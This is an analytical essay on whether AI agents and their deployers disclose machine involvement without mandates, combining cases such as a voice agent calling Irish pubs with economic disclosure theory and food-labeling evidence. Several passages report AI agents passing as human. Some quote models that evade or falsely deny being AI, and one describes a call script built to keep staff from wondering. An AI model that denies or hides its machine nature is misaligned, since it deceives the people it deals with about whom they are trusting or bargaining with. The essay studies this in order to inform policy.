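# Will AI agents and their deployers disclose machine involvement without mandates?

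## What an AI agent or its deployer could disclose

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone with little step-by-step direction, for example by making calls, negotiating, browsing or buying. Companies now sell agents that phone shops, answer tenants' emails and bargain with car dealers, and the people on the other side often take them for human. Machine disclosure means telling those people that a machine is acting. Some laws already require it. An old argument in economics is that such laws are mostly unnecessary because buyers take silence as a bad sign, so every seller with something better than the worst to report discloses it, and eventually nearly all sellers disclose. Economists developed this argument for facts like the quality of a product. Whether it applies to AI agents depends partly on what can be disclosed and who can disclose it.

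### A call to a tire shop

Suppose a driver who hates haggling pays a calling service to help her buy four winter tires, and the service's AI agent calls a small tire shop. The owner asks $640 for the set, including fitting. The agent asks for a lower price, turns down $610 and settles at $560. The owner books the job under the driver's name, assuming he has spoken with her or another person.

Every part of that call already exists. Pine's AI agent calls customer-service lines, waits on hold and bargains with the representative. The company's sales page, *Can an AI Call Customer Service for You?*, lists bill negotiation first among suitable tasks. CarEdge, a US company, negotiates with car dealers by email and text, using a throwaway address and phone number. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reports the company's own unaudited count of more than 137,000 negotiating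 sessions since July 2025.

The best-documented real case involved asking for a price rather than haggling over one. Over the St Patrick's Day weekend of 2026, AI engineer Matt Cortland had a voice agent he named Rachel call more than 3,000 pubs across Ireland to ask what they charged for a pint of Guinness. According to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), 2,052 pubs answered, more than 1,000 gave a price, and only a handful of staff seemed to realize that the caller was a machine. Angelo (2026), in *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*, reviewed some of the transcripts and came to the same view. One pub owner told Tech.eu that he'd had no idea Rachel was a machine and found it funny when he learned later.

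### Who could tell whom

Four parties could have told the tire shop owner that the caller was a machine. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to say so when asked. The calling service is the deployer, the business or person who puts an agent to work dealing with others, and it could have opened every call with a disclosure. The driver, as the user, could have asked for that disclosure. The agent could have identified itself unprompted, though whether it does depends on the developer's training and the deployer's instructions. One person can hold several of these roles. Cortland was both deployer and user, and he ran Rachel on ElevenLabs, a voice platform owned by someone else.

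With the job divided like this, each party can leave disclosure to the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found no documented default disclosure for 21 of them. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left it to the business to inform people. The Index concludes that most agents do not disclose by default, which is a little stronger than its evidence. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, and an agent with no documented disclosure may still tell people it is an AI. Control over the agents is in fact divided, because the platform cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

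The tire shop owner is the counterparty, meaning whoever the agent deals with. Counterparties vary as much as deployers do. Often a business uses the agent and the consumer doesn't know. Consumer Reports describes an AI voice agent called Pam that answers phones, books appointments and seeks new business for car dealerships. In Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), a man thought he had out-haggled a salesman, but he was dealing with an AI that had overpaid him. A counterparty can also be a website, which receives page requests rather than speech, or another agent. One of Rachel's calls reached a hotel chain's automated receptionist, and the two systems talked past each other without producing a price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long office marketplace, agents on both sides bargained over employees' belongings with the owners' full knowledge.

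Some people deal with an AI agent without choosing to, and may not notice that they have. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email for its user. The user knows about the AI, but the recipient may not. For a business agent with access to many tools, the paper treats even identifying everyone affected as a hard engineering problem.

### What there is to tell

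The shop owner didn't know that a machine was calling, whom it was calling for, or whether a person was following the call. In comments on AI phone calls, EPIC (2024), a US privacy group, similarly distinguished deception about who is responsible for a call from confusion about whether the voice is human.

In practice, deployers may disclose some of these facts and not others. Google introduced its calling system, Duplex, in 2018 and has now built it into the Gemini assistant, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Every call begins with a statement that an automated system is calling from Google, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*. CarEdge, the car-haggling service, gives dealers the buyer's name to ease the later handover but hides the buyer's real email address and phone number.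 Its description of the service doesn't mention telling dealers that software writes the messages, so a dealer could know who the buyer is and still think the buyer wrote them.

Supervision is harder to disclose in a sentence because it comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale defined by what the user does: operate the system, collaborate with it, act as its consultant, approve its steps, or only observe. The level can change even within one call. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) describes a phone feature that shows the user a live transcript and lets her join the call at any point; she has to step in for payments and health information. The level of supervision matters to the tire shop owner because a driver who slept through the negotiation may later reject the $560 price, whereas one who approved each counteroffer has agreed to it herself.

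A short opening statement can also become inaccurate during the call if a human takes over. Android Authority reported that when Google first showed Duplex introducing itself, a human was standing by to take over if the system had trouble. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* later put the share of fully automated calls at 99 percent, so "automated system" only partly described the remaining calls.

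### Forms and moments

The simplest disclosure is a sentence at the start of the conversation, and in that same post Google committed to giving one on every call. Cortland instead set Rachel up to confirm that it was an AI if anybody asked. On a screen, a deployer can label a chat window or an email. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) found that the labels on two chat services, Claude and Character.AI, were in small type, and suggests that the companies may have done this deliberately, to satisfy transparency rules without spoiling the experience.

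An agent can send websites a cryptographic signature, which is better than a label because it makes the disclosure verifiable. In disclosure theory, a statement is verifiable if the receiver can check it or if nobody can profitably fake it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends, and the site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among their 30 that did this.

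Each form of disclosure depends on different people. A label or a recorded announcement depends on the deployer, who can leave it out. A signature requires a developer to send it and a website to check it. An answer on request requires the developer to train the model to be honest and the counterparty to think to ask. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, prefer disclosure on request as a minimum because the behavior stays with the model in any phone line or app, and because it doesn't interrupt people who are enjoying role-play with a character they know to be artificial. They concede that it cannot directly help anyone who never thinks to ask.

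Rachel's script shows how serious that concession is. In early versions, the agent repeated the price back for confirmation. This lengthened the calls and gave staff time to grow suspicious, so Cortland cut it. In the final version, the agent asked for the price, said thanks and hung up. Cortland had a truthful answer ready if staff asked whether Rachel was an AI, but the script made that question unlikely. Nothing suggests he acted in bad faith, since he wanted pint prices and published the whole story, but a deployer with worse motives could copy the design.

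The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its wording. If a landlord announces in December that an AI now handles the mail, a tenant may have forgotten by the following autumn. A disclosure made after the deal is of little use to the tire shop owner, who has already given away $80. Exposure, in which the counterparty discovers by other means that an undisclosed machine was acting, also usually comes after the deal.

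### Silence, evasion and denial

The agent on the tire call could have failed to inform the owner through silence, evasion or false denial. In the call described above, it was silent, since the owner never asked whether it was a machine and it never told him. If he had asked whether he was speaking to a real person, the agent might have evaded the question by laughing and going back to the price of tires. It might also have given a false denial by answering that of course he was.

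Gausen and colleagues asked a set of AI models whether they were AI and classified the replies. One model, playing a character, evaded the question with "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything." Another denied it: "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy. Why do you ask?" Both replies were scored as failures to disclose, which is reasonable in a test of whether users get a straight answer. Pass rates depended heavily on the instructions a model had received. Evasion and denial need to be treated separately, however, when the question is whether disclosure will happen without mandates.

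In standard disclosure theory, the sender, who holds the information, can withhold it but cannot lie about it. Silence is then informative, provided the receiver knows there was something to disclose. The shop owner did not know, because it had not occurred to him that the caller might be a machine. Evasion gives him more information than silence, because he knows that he asked a question and got no answer. A false denial violates the assumption that the sender cannot lie. If he believes it, he is worse off than he was with silence, because he has an answer and will stop wondering.

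Real conversations don't always fit one category. When a bartender in Tipperary asked for the caller's name, Rachel replied that it was putting together a price comparison list, which was true but didn't answer the question. Cortland had also picked a warm Northern Irish accent in which a line about coming in for "a wee drink" would sound natural. That line makes no false statement about machines, but it implies that the caller is a person who wants a drink. Staying silent about being a machine while suggesting a human caller is closer to denial than staying silent in a flat synthetic voice.

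Deployers can also fail to disclose by accident. In *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, Landymore (2026) describes a tenant in North Carolina who owed $4,000 in rent and received an email accepting payment on November 30. Days later she received an eviction notice. By her account, the leasing office told her that its AI agent had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The agent's messages normally carried an AI label, but the ones she received did not. They also expressed sympathy about the hole in her bathroom ceiling, and she thought someone in the office had written them. Because the landlord seems to have intended to disclose, a receiver who assumes every missing label is deliberate would probably have misjudged this case.

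### Why one side wants to know and the other may not tell

Her case shows most of the reasons people want to know when a machine is involved. She trusted a promise because she thought an employee had made it. If she had known it came from an AI, she might have asked a person to confirm it. She also wants someone to answer for the promise, and has gone to court to reverse the eviction. Disclosure would not have settled who is responsible. A state senator who has tried for three years to pass a bill on AI notification told reporters that notification and liability are separate issues. He's right, because even a clearly labeled email would leave open whether the label binds the landlord to the promise or excuses him from it.

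People also decide what to confide based on who they think they are talking to. Angelo cites figures from Regal, a company that sells voice agents, showing that people talk to its AI 14% longer than to a human representative and give 22% longer answers, with details they would normally skip. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't show whether people knew they were talking to an AI. If they didn't know, they gave some of those details to a machine without choosing to. Fraud is the more serious worry, because a machine that passes for a relative or a bank clerk can try to deceive thousands of people cheaply. Gausen and colleagues add that honest human callers suffer too, because people who have to suspect every voice will also suspect them.

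A deployer's reasons for staying silent are mostly financial. The disclosure penalty is the business it loses by saying that a machine is acting. Had the tire shop owner known the caller was software, the owner might have hung up, or held at $640 on the view that software has no feelings to hurt and can't walk to another shop. An undisclosed agent also benefits from the small kindnesses people show each other. One Kilkenny bartender offered to buy Rachel's pint if the caller couldn't afford it. Persistence may also work better when the other side doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. CarEdge's own figures, as reported by Canadian Auto Dealer, show a saving of around $1,300 when the buyer stops the agent after two rounds and nearly $3,000 when it gets at least four. Part of that gap probably reflects dealers who were willing to keep negotiating, but a dealer who knew the persistence came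 from software might well stop replying sooner. About a third of the agent's messages already get no response.

Some deployers disclose anyway. Google began using its opening sentence voluntarily. Faisal traces it to the first public tests of Duplex, after an early demonstration had raised the question of whether the people answering knew what they were talking to. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself on Amazon's site. Amazon's requirement is a private rule, which a platform or a contract imposes on anyone who wants access. A mandate is a legal duty, such as the European Union's requirement that people who interact with an AI system be told so. An agent could say the same sentence on a phone call for any of these three reasons, so we can't tell whether disclosure would survive without the law unless we know why the agent discloses.

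### The question

The question is whether nearly all machine involvement would become known if no law required disclosure. "Nearly all" refers to encounters rather than companies, since one silent deployer can make 3,000 calls in a weekend. "Known" means that the counterparty correctly believes a machine is acting, early enough to do something about it, whether somebody told him or he worked it out from what the caller left unsaid. Private rules may stay in place, because they could lead to disclosure without a law. On these terms, Google's calls count towards a yes and almost all of Rachel's towards a no. The tire shop owner counts towards a yes only if he would have known before he said $560.

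## Why silence should lead to disclosure, and what can stop it

The argument that AI agents and their deployers will disclose voluntarily goes back to two papers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows his product's quality and faces buyers who don't. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman on commission who may report or conceal any of the facts he has. Both papers assume the seller cannot lie and conclude that he will tell buyers everything that matters to them, a result economists call unraveling.

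Grossman explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If he leaves the label blank, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If he promises at least six, they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

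### How silence loses its value

Suppose a product has one of five qualities, 1 to 5, all equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A seller can prove his product's quality for free or say nothing. If every seller says nothing, buyers pay the average, 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s can get more by proving their quality, and once they do, the average among the silent sellers drops.

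| Qualities still silent | What buyers pay for silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

In the end, the seller of a product of quality 1 is paid 1 whether or not he discloses its quality, and buyers know the quality of every product, including the one nobody described.

Buyers can work through these rounds by reasoning alone. Grossman's buyers have never met the seller and will never deal with him again, but they still reach the last row by asking themselves why he would keep quiet. That matters for AI agents, which often call a business only once. Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where many sellers compete, but he found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist.

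Milgrom's proof instead starts from the fact that a salesman can always prove the truth, so he never has to accept less than his product is worth. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so salesmen as a group can't get more than their products are worth. Since none gets less, each gets exactly what his own product is worth. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He has to rule out one odd outcome, in which the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman tells him and the salesman therefore tells him nothing useful. He excludes it because a buyer holding solid proof would not really ignore it.

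### What the argument assumes

Disclosure has to be free or nearly free for unraveling to occur. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that a cost stops unraveling only if some senders would be worse off disclosing than staying silent and having buyers assume the worst of them.

The disclosure also has to be verifiable. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Such a doctor can instead offer a warranty, such as a payment if the illness comes back, and patients will suspect a doctor who offers less than full cover. A company that employs human callers could similarly promise $1,000 to any customer who received a call from a machine. But a warranty needs an event that both sides can observe later, such as the ulcer's return, and a customer may never learn that the caller was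 software.

The receiver must know that the sender has the information. If the apple seller might not have counted, a blank label has an innocent explanation. Deployers usually meet this condition, because a business that puts an AI agent on the phone knows it has done so. But a label can still go missing by accident, as it did from the landlord's emails.

Milgrom points out that his model relies on a stronger assumption, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A caller who gives a name, a company and a reason for calling may sound as if he has covered everything. Milgrom also shows that when the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he heard. The opening sentence of a phone call has room for perhaps two facts, and a deployer will choose them carefully.

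Receivers must also agree on what counts as good news, and they must be skeptical of silence. Even then, some high-quality sellers stay silent because they think boasting looks insecure, a behavior economists call countersignaling.

Finally, the receiver needs a range of possible responses. In the example, buyers could cut their offer from 3 to 2 to 1.5. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that unraveling can fail when the receiver has only a few choices, such as buying or not buying. Suppose the price is fixed at 2.5 and buyers only decide whether to pay it. If all sellers are silent, the expected quality is 3, so buyers pay, and the seller of a 5 gains nothing by proving it. People who answer phone calls often have similarly few choices, since their main decision is whether to hang up.

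### Humans and machines

With AI agents, the receiver has only two types of caller to tell apart, humans and machines. Let h be the value of a human caller to the receiver, a the lower value of a machine caller, and m the share of callers who are machines. The receiver treats each caller according to what he expects that caller to be worth. Suppose the tire shop owner would take $80 off the price for a human and $20 off for a machine.

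If humans can prove that they are human, unraveling takes one step. A caller who proves nothing would get something between $20 and $80, so every human offers proof. The owner then concludes that any caller who doesn't is a machine, even though the machines have disclosed nothing.

If humans cannot prove it, everyone sounds the same, and the owner values a silent caller at the average:

(1 − m)h + ma = h − m(h − a)

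A machine that admits what it is gets a. By saying nothing it gains the difference:

h − m(h − a) − a = (1 − m)(h − a)

This is the disclosure penalty. When one caller in ten is a machine, a silent caller gets $74 off and the penalty is $54. The penalty falls to $30 when half of callers are machines and to $6 when nine in ten are.

Each human caller therefore gets m(h − a) less than he would if the owner could tell he was human. The difference is $6 when machines are rare and $54 when they make up nine-tenths of calls. Across all callers, the humans' losses equal the machines' gains. The owner loses nothing on average if he estimates m correctly. In the original call, he lost money because he gave the full $80, as if no callers were machines.

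The penalty for disclosing shrinks as machines become common, but it never turns into a reward. Even at m = 0.99, the formula gives a deployer a reason not to disclose, though one so weak that a platform's rule or a little goodwill could easily outweigh it. Humans, by contrast, would by then pay a good deal for a credential proving that a person is present. While machines are rare, humans might not bother with such a credential even if it were free, because an owner who only decides whether to stay on the line will stay for any caller who is probably human.

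Most of the evidence supports putting h above a, but it comes more from texts and pictures than from phone calls. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarizes earlier research, including 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted work less after learning that AI was involved, even if they had already suspected it. In another experiment it summarizes, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label named AI as the maker.

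The same summary describes the Replicant Effect, in which people mark down AI-written text in settings where they believe the content is a mix of AI and human writing. If the effect carries over to calls, h − a varies with the setting. Where everyone expects a machine, such as on an airline's rebooking line, the gap itself may close, and the penalty would then fall faster than the formula implies.

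### When the machine is welcome

The prediction reverses if a is above h. The machine is then the better type, so a deployer that can prove it is using one does so, and the receiver takes silence to mean a human. A customer with an embarrassing question about a debt might prefer software, and so might anyone who wants an answer at three in the morning. In those settings, deployers should advertise their machines even without a law requiring it.

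In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew that a language model had been involved. The study suggests that readers who are unsure about authorship look for robotic phrases instead of judging the content, and that disclosure lets them concentrate on the content. Many of these experts also favored disclosure on principle, and they are not typical of people who answer phones. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that all receivers rank human and machine involvement the same way. A deployer that uses the same script on every call has to go by the average receiver, so it will stay silent if most receivers mind machine involvement, even though disclosure would have pleased some of them.

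The claim "I am a machine" is easy to believe, which favors disclosure. Where receivers prefer humans, making the claim loses the speaker business, so a human has no reason to make it. Where they prefer machines, a human might be tempted to pose as one, but he would have trouble keeping it up because the receiver could test him by asking for a summary of a 40-page contract in two seconds.

Where humans get better treatment, a machine gains as much as a human does from saying "I am human," so the claim doesn't help the receiver tell them apart. At least in a text chat, no good test can back up the claim either, because a current AI model can type almost anything a person can.

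*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 786 participants worked in three-member online teams on analytical, creative and ethical tasks. In many of the teams, one or two members were unannounced AI agents. Participants then judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI, which was no better than chance. People who knew more about AI did no better. A computer model could separate humans from machines very accurately using clues in the chats, but participants relied on other things, such as fast replies and fluent or scripted-sounding language, which had little to do with who was typing. Software might therefore one day tell people whether they are dealing with a machine, though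 developers who wanted their agents to pass as human could then train them against the detector.

A law against lying could also make "I am human" believable. If deployers were likely to be fined heavily for a false claim, human callers could say the sentence, and receivers could treat anyone who avoided it as a machine. Grossman assumed truthful sellers partly because he wanted to know what a duty to disclose adds once lying is illegal, and in his model it adds nothing. For AI agents, that conclusion depends on somebody catching the lie, and a deployer who uses a synthetic voice and a throwaway number runs little risk of being caught.

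### A test with secret numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin turned the five-quality example into a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). According to their 2018 revision, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, took part in the main sessions at Harvard Business School, playing 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it or skip, but could not report a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew these rules and knew that a blank message meant the sender had decided to skip.

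The researchers showed some players the true number after every round and showed others nothing until the session was over. The table compares two groups that differed only in this feedback. In both groups, players switched at random between sending and receiving.

| | Theory | No feedback | Feedback every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 100% | 93% | 96% |
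| Senders who reported a 3 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | any share | 11% | 11% |
| Average number behind a blank message | 1 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank message | 1 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling went about halfway. Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, but disclosure stalled at 2. Without feedback, a sender holding a 2 did better by not reporting it, because receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.28 on average. Senders in the no-feedback group understood this. When asked at the end what receivers had guessed, they gave an average answer of 2.14, close to the actual figure.

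Receivers understood senders less well. In the same group, they thought senders had reported 28% of the 2s, when senders had actually reported 43%. They therefore overestimated how many 2s senders had left blank, and guessed too high. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one last guess, receivers lost about as large a share of their possible earnings as before. Doubling the range to ten numbers made no real difference either.

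Seeing their own mistakes helped receivers guess more accurately. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after a blank, close to the true average of 1.46. Those without feedback still guessed 2.09, when the true average was 1.67.

General statistics were less useful. In a VoxEU article about the 2015 version, the three researchers reported that telling receivers how often senders disclosed each number improved their guesses, and recommended this as a realistic policy. The 2018 revision tested the idea again by showing players the totals for their whole session and then running five more rounds. Guesses didn't improve, and if anything rose a little. These results offer little evidence that a regulator could make people skeptical by publishing the share of calls that machines make.

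The experiment tested the theory under more favorable conditions than a phone call would offer. Its receivers knew that the sender held a number, could have reported it for free, and had chosen not to. The tire shop owner knew none of this and would not have learned from experience. Jin and colleagues suggest that voluntary disclosure might work for the crunchiness of cereal, which buyers discover when they eat it, but less well for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. An undisclosed machine is more like the fat, because when the customer turns up for his tires, nothing about him reveals whether a machine negotiated for him.

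### Receivers who never wonder

To explain the high guesses, Jin and colleagues estimated how naive their receivers were. In their model, a fully naive receiver ignores the sender's choice to stay silent and treats all five numbers as equally likely. Their estimates for whole groups are loose. The weight on naive beliefs ranged from 3% to 56% without feedback and with changing roles, and from almost zero to 14% with feedback. The estimates for individuals are more informative, because most people were close to either fully naive or not naive at all. It therefore makes sense to model naivety in the human-or-machine case as the share of receivers who are naive, n.

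Naive players in the laboratory started from the right odds, but someone who has never considered that a caller might be a machine starts from m = 0 and values a silent caller at h. Suppose first that humans can prove they are human. Skeptical receivers then value silence at a, but naive ones still value it at h, so a machine gains n(h − a) on average by staying silent. Unraveling fails even though every human has offered proof, because naive receivers don't notice when it is missing.

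If humans can't prove it, skeptics value silence at h − m(h − a) and naive receivers at h. The disclosure penalty becomes:

(h − a)[1 − (1 − n)m]

With no naive receivers, this is the earlier formula. With only naive receivers, the penalty is the whole gap, h − a, however many machines there are. Naive receivers raise the penalty most when machines are common. At the tire shop, where nine in ten callers are machines, the penalty was $6 when every owner was skeptical, but it is $33 if half the owners are naive. As m approaches 1, the penalty falls towards n(h − a).

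So the spread of machines won't lead to disclosure unless people notice the spread and n falls. That will probably happen to some extent, since news stories and clumsy robot callers make people wonder whether they are talking to a machine. But people learn slowly from their own encounters when they never find out whether they spoke to one, and most of the bar staff who spoke to the Guinness-price caller had no reason to think about the call again.

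The team experiment by Yan and colleagues gives an idea of n's starting value. Participants took 52% of their AI teammates for human and were unsure about another 16%, even though the researchers had asked them directly whether each teammate was AI, which would make people more suspicious. People in ordinary conversations aren't asked this, so they probably make the wrong assumption more often.

Vanity may slow the learning further. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran disclosure games in which the hidden fact was sometimes about the receiver. Receivers were much less skeptical of senders' silence when the skeptical conclusion would have hurt their self-image, but no more skeptical than usual when it would have flattered them. The man who believed he had out-haggled a BMW salesman likewise had reason not to wonder whether the salesman was software. For the same reason,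 people may be less suspicious of agents that flatter, sympathize or lose gracefully at bargaining.

### When the receiver sets the price

So far, callers whom the receiver values more have also received better treatment. That is not always the case, and when it isn't, unraveling can fail even if proof is free and receivers are perfectly skeptical.

Suppose the buyer has private information about how much she would pay, and the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer willing to pay the most is the most valuable to the seller, but she also has the most reason to hide her limit. If she proves that she would pay $800, the seller charges her $800 and she gains nothing from the deal. *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) shows that such a buyer does best by disclosing part of what she knows.

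In one of their examples, converted here to tires, drivers value a set at anything from $400 to $800, all amounts equally likely, and the set costs the shop $200. A shop that can't tell drivers apart earns most by charging $500, and the quarter of drivers who value the tires at less don't buy. Suppose drivers can now choose to prove that they value the tires at less than $500. The shop's best price for those who do is $400, so they buy, and most pay a little less than the tires are worth to them. Everyone else stays silent and pays $500 as before. The shop can infer from their silence only that they would pay at least $500.

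Disclosing machine involvement can reveal the same kind of information. The driver in the tire example hired an agent because she hates haggling, and people who hate haggling tend to pay the asking price. An owner who hears that an agent is calling can guess that a busy customer with a spending limit is using it. He may prefer such callers because they are quick and serious, but still refuse to go below $640. In the earlier notation, the agent could stay silent even when a is above h.

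Grossman and Milgrom each found a single outcome, full disclosure. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) find a wide range of possible outcomes, from full disclosure to none, when the receiver sets the terms and the sender never gains by revealing everything. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. For example, callers will talk if shops assume the worst of every silent caller, but they can stay silent if shops treat silence as normal.

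In insurance, an applicant with a good genetic test might want to show it to the insurer, but once some applicants do, the rest may have to as well. In 2008, the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests, partly out of concern that a right to disclose would become a duty in practice.

Whether an AI agent should disclose that it is an AI depends heavily on whether the counterparty has rivals. Grossman's informed seller sets his own price, and Milgrom's buyer and salesman both take the price as given, so in neither model can the receiver use the information against the sender. A driver whose agent can call six tire shops is close to that situation. She has little to lose by letting the agent say it is an AI, because a shop owner who responds by holding at $640 will probably lose the job to the next shop. If there is only one shop in town, she has a reason to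 have the agent withhold that information.

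## Nutrition labels on food

Salad dressing meets most of the conditions for unraveling. The manufacturer knows how much fat is in the bottle, printing the figure costs little, and shoppers can trust it because false labels are illegal. Everyone pays the shelf price, and rival brands are on the same shelf. Until the 1990s, most American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made them compulsory on most foods from May 1994. The Act also set rules for voluntary health claims, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Economists could then compare the same supermarket shelves before and after labels became compulsory.

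### Salad dressing

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined data from dressing labels with supermarket scanner data from before and after the Act made labels mandatory. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, as the theory predicts, but most higher-fat dressings did not, including many with a moderate amount of fat. The unlabeled dressings therefore still varied widely in fat. After labels became mandatory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell significantly.

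That fall is the best clue to what shoppers had been thinking. Someone who already assumes that an unlabeled dressing is among the fattiest has no reason to change brands when a label confirms it. Some shoppers must therefore have thought the fattiest dressings were leaner than they were, or not thought about fat until they saw the number.

Shoppers' mistake would also explain why makers of dressings with a middling amount of fat stayed silent, as many senders holding a 2 did in the laboratory game. If shoppers guess that an unlabeled dressing has 7 grams of fat per serving, a maker whose dressing has 14 gains nothing by printing the figure.

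Economists have drawn different conclusions from this study. Mathios called voluntary unraveling an important market mechanism. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, cite his results as a sign that unraveling may fail even where disclosure is cheap and credible. Both readings fit the evidence, because shoppers who wanted a low-fat dressing could find one without a labeling law, while those choosing among ordinary dressings had to guess the fat content.

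Comparing sales before and after a law can't fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the publicity that came with them. Some makers may also have left off nutrition information because of cost. Progressive Grocer's *Study*, a trade-press report on research into the effects of nutrition labels, put the cost of changing about 250,000 food labels at $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 per label, which might matter to a small company. Deployers of AI agents don't have this reason not to disclose, because adding an opening sentence that discloses machine involvement costs almost nothing.

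### Other foods

Mojduszka and Caswell (2000), in *A Test of Nutritional Quality Signaling in Food Markets*, tested Grossman's model more broadly. They estimated how a product's nutritional quality and price affected its chance of carrying a voluntary label, and concluded that companies did not reliably signal quality before the Act.

Their detailed results are harder to interpret. According to a summary by the USDA Economic Research Service, nearly all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads carried labels in 1992–93, whatever their nutritional quality. Results for other food groups were largely inconclusive. The agency's economists treat the near-universal labeling as evidence against Grossman, because they take his model to predict labels only on the better products. But his argument ends with almost everyone disclosing, so unraveling may have already run its course in these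 food groups. Label counts alone can't rule out another explanation, that companies labeled everything as a matter of policy, without considering what shoppers would infer from a missing label.

A missing nutrition label was unusual on yogurt, but on salad dressing it suggested that the product was high in fat. Shoppers would have had to learn a separate rule for each kind of food. People who answer phones face a similar problem. When a caller doesn't mention a machine, what they can infer depends on whether the call is from an airline or from someone asking the price of tires.

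*Can Information Costs Affect Consumer Choice?* (Kiesel and Villas-Boas, 2010) reports a later experiment that looked directly for this kind of inference. In the fall of 2007, the researchers put nutrition tags on the shelves below some brands of microwave popcorn in five stores for four weeks, and compared sales there with sales in 27 other stores of the same chain. They found no consistent evidence that shoppers thought worse of the popcorn without tags. But this is a weak test of whether shoppers are skeptical of sellers who stay silent, because the researchers chose which products to tag and every packet already carried the compulsory nutrition panel.

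The popcorn tags are better evidence that sellers can misjudge which claims will appeal to buyers. "Low calorie" and "no trans fat" tags raised sales, but "low fat" tags reduced them, especially when they also mentioned approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kiesel and Villas-Boas suggest that shoppers expected low-fat popcorn to taste worse. A maker might therefore leave a leaner product unlabeled for fear of losing sales, so a missing label doesn't reliably indicate poor quality.

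### Numbers without an explanation

Mathios's earlier paper, *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* (1998), examined the Act's limits on health claims for cooking oil. Unraveling was hardly an issue in that market because nearly every bottle already had a nutrition label. All cooking oils contain about 14 grams of fat per serving, which put them over the FDA's limit for health claims. From May 1993, a canola oil maker could still print its low saturated-fat figure but could no longer say on the label that less saturated fat was better for the heart. Canola brands had made that claim in their advertising for years.

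Mathios had sales data from 20 stores in a fairly upscale New York chain, covering one week in every four months from October 1992 to October 1994. In all 20 stores, the average saturated fat in the oil people bought rose after the ban. In the store with the fewest college graduates, for example, it rose from 1.56 to 1.71 grams per serving, when the oils on sale ranged only from 1 to 2 grams. The increase remained after he adjusted for prices and promotions. But only two of the seven weeks came before the ban, and several oils were on special offer in both, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

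The direction makes sense if shoppers need to know why a number matters as well as what it is. Earlier evidence from breakfast cereal is consistent with this. In the mid-1980s, Kellogg's advertised a link between fiber and cancer prevention despite a federal ban on such claims, and regulators did not stop it. Dranove and Jin summarize research by Ippolito and Mathios showing that shoppers switched to higher-fiber cereals once companies could make health claims.

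"This is an automated system" is also a bare fact. The tire shop owner who hears it still doesn't know whether the caller can commit the driver to a price, or whether the driver can later disown the deal. The deployer has little reason to explain the drawbacks, but a competitor that employs people has more, just as canola makers had reason to talk about saturated fat.

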